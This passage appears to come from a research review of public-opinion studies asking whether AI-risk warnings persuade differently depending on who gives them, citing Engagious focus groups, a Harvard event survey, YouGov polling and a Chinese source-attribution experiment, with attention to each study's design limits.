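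The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Respondents named university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, and one in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so it would welcome these answers, but they fit Pew's findings about technology leaders.

### Whether the messenger changes the message

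Polls cannot show whether a warning persuades fewer people because an AI executive gives it. The consulting firm Engagious came close to testing this in the summer of 2026, with focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, in late July, they heard a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

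For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men in its script with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". But it also rewrote other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the break-in story may not account for the whole effect. People in the first round supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which suggests that the executives' credibility mattered little to that support.

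A warning from someone who doesn't run an AI company can be persuasive, at least to an audience that chose to hear it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, which predicts extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, almost the wording of the extinction statement. Among newcomers to the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it, but 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The study had no comparison group that heard the same case from the head of an AI company.

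Other research does not test how much the speaker matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction moved them less than jobs or children did, but it did not vary the speaker. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* describes a 2026 poll that presented five statements about AI from Pope Leo XIV and prominent AI leaders and critics without naming them. Majorities agreed with most of the statements. Showing the names to half the respondents would have revealed how much the speaker affected their answers.

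*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the source of an AI warning. In April 2026, researchers showed 635 Chinese adults a mock social media post about a risk from AI, randomly attributed to AI companies, scientists, governments, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system, and measured how credible people found it. Zhang released the raw data that June without summarizing the results. The experiment did not vary whether the company was still building what it warned about, and no published experiment appears to have tested that with Altman, Hassabis, Amodei or Musk as the speaker.
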